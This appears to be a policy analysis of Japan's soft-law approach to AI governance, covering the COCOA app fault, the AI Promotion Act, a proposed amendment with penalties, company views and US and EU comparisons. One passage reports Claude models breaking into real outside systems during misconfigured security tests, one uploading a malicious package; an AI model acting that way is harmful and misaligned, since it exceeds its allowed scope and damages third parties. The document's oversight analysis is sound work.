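For months, the COVID-19 contact app COCOA did not work properly on Android phones, which shows how the cycle of checking and correction can fail in practice. Fujita sat on the app's expert panel. In 2022, Bito, Hayashi, Fujita and colleagues published a survey on what people would trade for such an app, but those preferences depend on the app working.

The health ministry released the app in June 2020. It used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close together, and it was supposed to alert users if somebody they had been near later reported an infection. An update in late September stopped these alerts on Android. In November, a software developer described the fault on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, but the ministry did not announce it until 3 February 2021. A corrected version came out on 18 February.

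The fault went unannounced for about four months, but the repair took about two weeks once the ministry acknowledged the problem. No statute stood in the way, so more flexible rules would not have made much difference. The ministry needed people to keep testing the alerts on real phones and to act on reports from outside.

Part of the difficulty was that COCOA, to protect privacy, kept the record of contacts on each person's phone, so officials had no central list where they could see that alerts had stopped. They could still have found the fault by placing a few test phones side by side after every update and reporting a mock infection.

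## Japan's soft law on AI in practice, and whether it can handle serious risk

Japan's national AI policy is a much larger trial of quickly revisable rules than the COCOA app was. It took its present form in April 2024, when METI and the communications ministry merged three older sets of guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business. These recommend safeguards to companies that develop, provide or use AI, and they adopt agile governance. The ministries had updated them twice by March 2025, according to Yoshinaga's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), and version 1.2 followed in March 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), the next version is due in March 2027 and will cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, including how companies should limit an agent's permissions and stop it when it malfunctions.

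A company that ignores the guidelines breaks no law, and the AI Promotion Act did not change this. Parliament passed the Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The Cabinet Office's reasons for the Act were that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many people were uneasy about the risks. The Act created a headquarters in which the prime minister and the whole cabinet set AI policy. Article 7 calls for businesses to cooperate with that policy but carries no penalty. Article 16, which also carries no penalty, lets the government gather information, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice.

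In February 2024 the ruling party's AI project team outlined a stricter bill that would have made developers of advanced systems notify the government and report to it, but the Act left these duties out. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 white paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggests that the party considered the bill mainly to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world.

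The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan under the Act in December 2025 and published a draft revision about six months later. It had in mind the risk of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. When ministers settled the draft of the second plan on 10 July 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi said the government would also review the AI law so that it could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A third plan is due around June 2027.

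### Whether the cycle is working

In CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (2025), Habuka, METI's former lead author, describes the Act as a plan-do-check-act cycle for the whole of society. The government has planned quickly, but the checking is much less advanced.

In autumn 2026 the Cabinet Office set up a working group to decide whether the Basic Plan's indicators are suitable. The group is to settle the indicators and monitoring method by March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The government will have written two plans before deciding how to tell whether either worked. It asked the group about adoption, changes in how organisations work and the amount of investment. A count of accidents or near misses would be a better measure of safety.

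Even on adoption, the results are mixed. According to KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, a 2026 review of Japan's strategy by Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama in *Risk Sciences* found that personal use of generative AI had risen sharply since the Act, but that small firms had not narrowed the gap with large ones. In a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers, only 8.9% of those in medicine, care and welfare said their workplace had introduced or was trying generative AI, compared with 46.8% in information and communications. The survey came before most of the new policy, so it can't measure the policy's effect, but it supports Fujita's view that hospitals had barely begun to adopt AI.

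Public participation is also thin. An expert group reviewing the guidelines' section on risk met three times between August and October 2026, but its secretariat did not publish its explanatory papers for any of the meetings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). This makes it hard for citizens to help revise the list of risks, because they have not seen it.

The best evidence that the cycle works comes from Article 16. The government used it to make inquiries, and some companies did not cooperate. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group recorded these refusals and proposed an amendment to the Act, 日本時事新聞 reports, though the group did not name the companies or describe the inquiries. Here the government tried a rule, found a fault and began to fix it, though with hard law. This is closer to METI's model than publishing another edition of a plan.

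The group's outline would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. The government could recommend measures and then order them. It would punish a company only for failing to report or disobeying an order, so neglecting safety would not be an offence in itself. The duties would cover only a few dangers, mainly cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and unexpected behaviour that seriously disrupts society.

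On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines, and ministers want to submit it to parliament soon, according to Jiji Press in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen, or about $628,000. The working group's outline gave no amounts.

### Whether companies follow voluntary rules

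Wang and Yokoyama warn that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare, high-impact events. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (2026) adds that companies without a legal mandate may interpret principles in their own favour or ignore them. *Shimbun Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, attacked the government in August 2026 because its new principles for generative AI and copyright have neither legal force nor penalties. Even *Norms in New Technological Domains*, which is fairly sympathetic to soft law, accepts that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and that malicious actors will not follow them.

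Yoshinaga argues that guidelines carry more weight in Japan than their legal status suggests. Companies expect that ignoring one will damage their reputation, lose them government support or bring stricter rules later. The leading firms also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which commits them to the result. This is plausible for a large Japanese manufacturer that deals with METI every month. But Yoshinaga offers no figures on compliance, and the companies that declined to answer the government's inquiries evidently did not feel enough pressure. At most half of the regional record networks adopted the health ministry's consent guidance, though the guidance was only a set of examples. Yoshinaga herself writes that stronger regulation may be necessary if soft law cannot ensure responsible use.

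Habuka instead defends Japan's approach by pointing out that privacy law, copyright law and safety regulations already carry penalties, which apply to a company that breaks the law by using AI. He explains that enforcement in Japan depends on whether harm has occurred, whereas the EU can act against a company for skipping a required procedure.

This is a good answer where a strong sector law exists, as with medical devices, but a weaker one for general-purpose models. A member of the Cabinet Office working group pointed out that sector laws govern AI close to the point of use, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

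Existing law is also unclear about who pays. If an AI agent buys something its owner did not want, the owner, service provider and developer can each blame another. A government panel of 12 experts began work on liability and compensation on 24 November 2026 and hopes to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press in *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). Its chair, Shishido, formerly of METI's study group, also leads the working group on the AI law. He predicted a larger role for civil law and the courts six years ago, but the rules on liability have not yet been written.

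### What the government can find out

The gap in knowledge between companies and officials, which Yanagawa had pointed out, also makes it hard to revise rules sensibly. Members of the working group said that voluntary information gathering works in some areas and fails in others, and one suggested it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. They also noted that Article 16 is written for cases where somebody's rights have already been infringed. It is therefore doubtful whether the government could use it to ask about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

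Officials would also have to understand the answers. *Norms in New Technological Domains* reports that only METI and the communications ministry have any AI expertise, and that theirs is limited. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the policy, borrows most of its staff from those ministries for short periods. A reporting duty would do little good if officials couldn't tell a serious report from a routine one, so the proposal to enlarge the AI Safety Institute may matter as much as the penalties.

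Companies object that compulsory reports can expose trade secrets and duplicate work they do for other governments. The working group heard from six companies on 11 November. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted requests limited to what their purpose requires. Google asked the government not to impose duties before a model's release, and to limit incident reports to cases of serious actual damage in Japan. Anthropic's Japanese branch, by contrast, called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding duties for the most advanced developers, including a duty to report serious incidents. But it also wanted one evaluation and one report to count in every country.

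Google's proposal would limit paperwork but exclude near misses. Near-miss reports are among the most useful in medicine and aviation, because people can learn from them before anybody is hurt.

### Harm that moves faster than the review

Wang and Yokoyama's warning about rare, severe events is most serious when a failure cannot be undone, which can happen with AI models as well as pathogens. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in UK rules.

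Wang and Yokoyama partly answer this themselves. The government can revise the Basic Plan every year without reopening the law. It kept revising the plan through a change of prime minister, and in 2026 it moved faster than the yearly schedule. But a new plan cannot compel developers to act, and within months of adopting the second one, ministers had decided to reopen the law. That decision also counts against Wang and Yokoyama's other worry, that a law written to promote AI would make regulation harder to introduce later.

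Incidents disclosed in 2026 show how much currently depends on the developers. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that the models had instructions describing a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The harm began during testing, before any rule about products on sale would have applied. Outsiders learned of it in some detail because Anthropic investigated and published its findings. This counts in favour of voluntary control but also shows its weakness, since a less candid company could have said much less.

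OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A developer can evidently hold back a product for safety reasons despite the commercial cost. But OpenAI set the standard and made the decision itself, and a competitor with a lower standard could have released a similar model.

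Japan's guidelines will give fuller advice on limiting and stopping agents in March 2027, seven or eight months after Anthropic's first disclosure. That is quick for a guideline but slow compared with the pace of model releases, since OpenAI replaced the shelved model with GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

METI's study group had not settled which activities are dangerous enough to need detailed rules. The draft amendment begins to define them by combining a model's capability with particular dangers. However, it would penalize a company only after the company defied a government request or order. Some members of the working group had raised emergency orders and direct penalties, but the outline rejects direct penalties for how companies develop or use AI.

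### Foreign developers

The government seems to have OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and both are American. Members of the working group feared that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese firms, and SB Intuitions made the same complaint. Yoshinaga thinks foreign companies may also face restrictions on their operations or closer oversight if they ignore the guidelines. The draft amendment would provide a firmer basis for overseeing foreign companies, since it would cover any foreign service with a certain level of use in Japan.

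Access to Japanese customers gives the government some leverage over a company that sells to them, but none over a criminal abroad who attacks a Japanese hospital with a downloaded model, and little over a test in another country that goes wrong. Japan depends on other governments in those cases, so the second Basic Plan seeks closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers. *Norms in New Technological Domains* describes this as a long-standing choice. Japan cannot set standards for the world as the United States or the EU might, so it tries to make different countries' rules work together.

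### Binding rules that leave the method open

Several American states have passed laws that bind the largest AI developers but let them choose their own safeguards. The Paypers described the New York and California duties in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
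|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law shows how a rule can be both agile and binding. The developer writes its own framework, explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. It must review the framework at least once a year and can change it without asking the legislature. But it must also follow the framework, and the state can seek a fine if it doesn't. Developers must also report incidents by a deadline, so officials get evidence long before an annual review.

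The sanctions are light. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company it covers. The EU, by contrast, can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. A developer could also write an undemanding framework and follow it faithfully, which is METI's old problem with companies that comply only formally. Illinois's auditors may catch a company that breaks its promises, but they would find it harder to object that the promises were too modest.

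The EU's AI Act is more prescriptive. Providers of high-risk systems must set up risk management, technical documentation and quality control. These duties were to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, largely because the technical standards were not ready. So a detailed statute can need revision before it has taken effect. Co-regulation could face the same problem, because it also relies on somebody finishing the detailed rules on time.

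Fujita's co-regulation has the same basic structure as the American laws but differs in who writes the details. In California each developer writes its own rules, whereas Fujita wants shared standards modeled on clinical guidelines, which a single company would find harder to weaken. Illinois's audits come closer to the outside checks he asks for, but they will also start from the developer's own framework.

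Japan's draft amendment will probably not bring medicine much closer to Fujita's version of agile governance. It leaves sector-specific problems to existing laws and guidelines, and it may exempt AI built for a narrow purpose, so it most likely would not cover software that marks tumours on X-rays. The liability panel is more relevant to his argument. 日本時事新聞 reports that, besides contracts made by AI agents, the panel is considering how far AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Fujita raised this question about Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act. The panel plans to settle its basic approach by the end of 2026.
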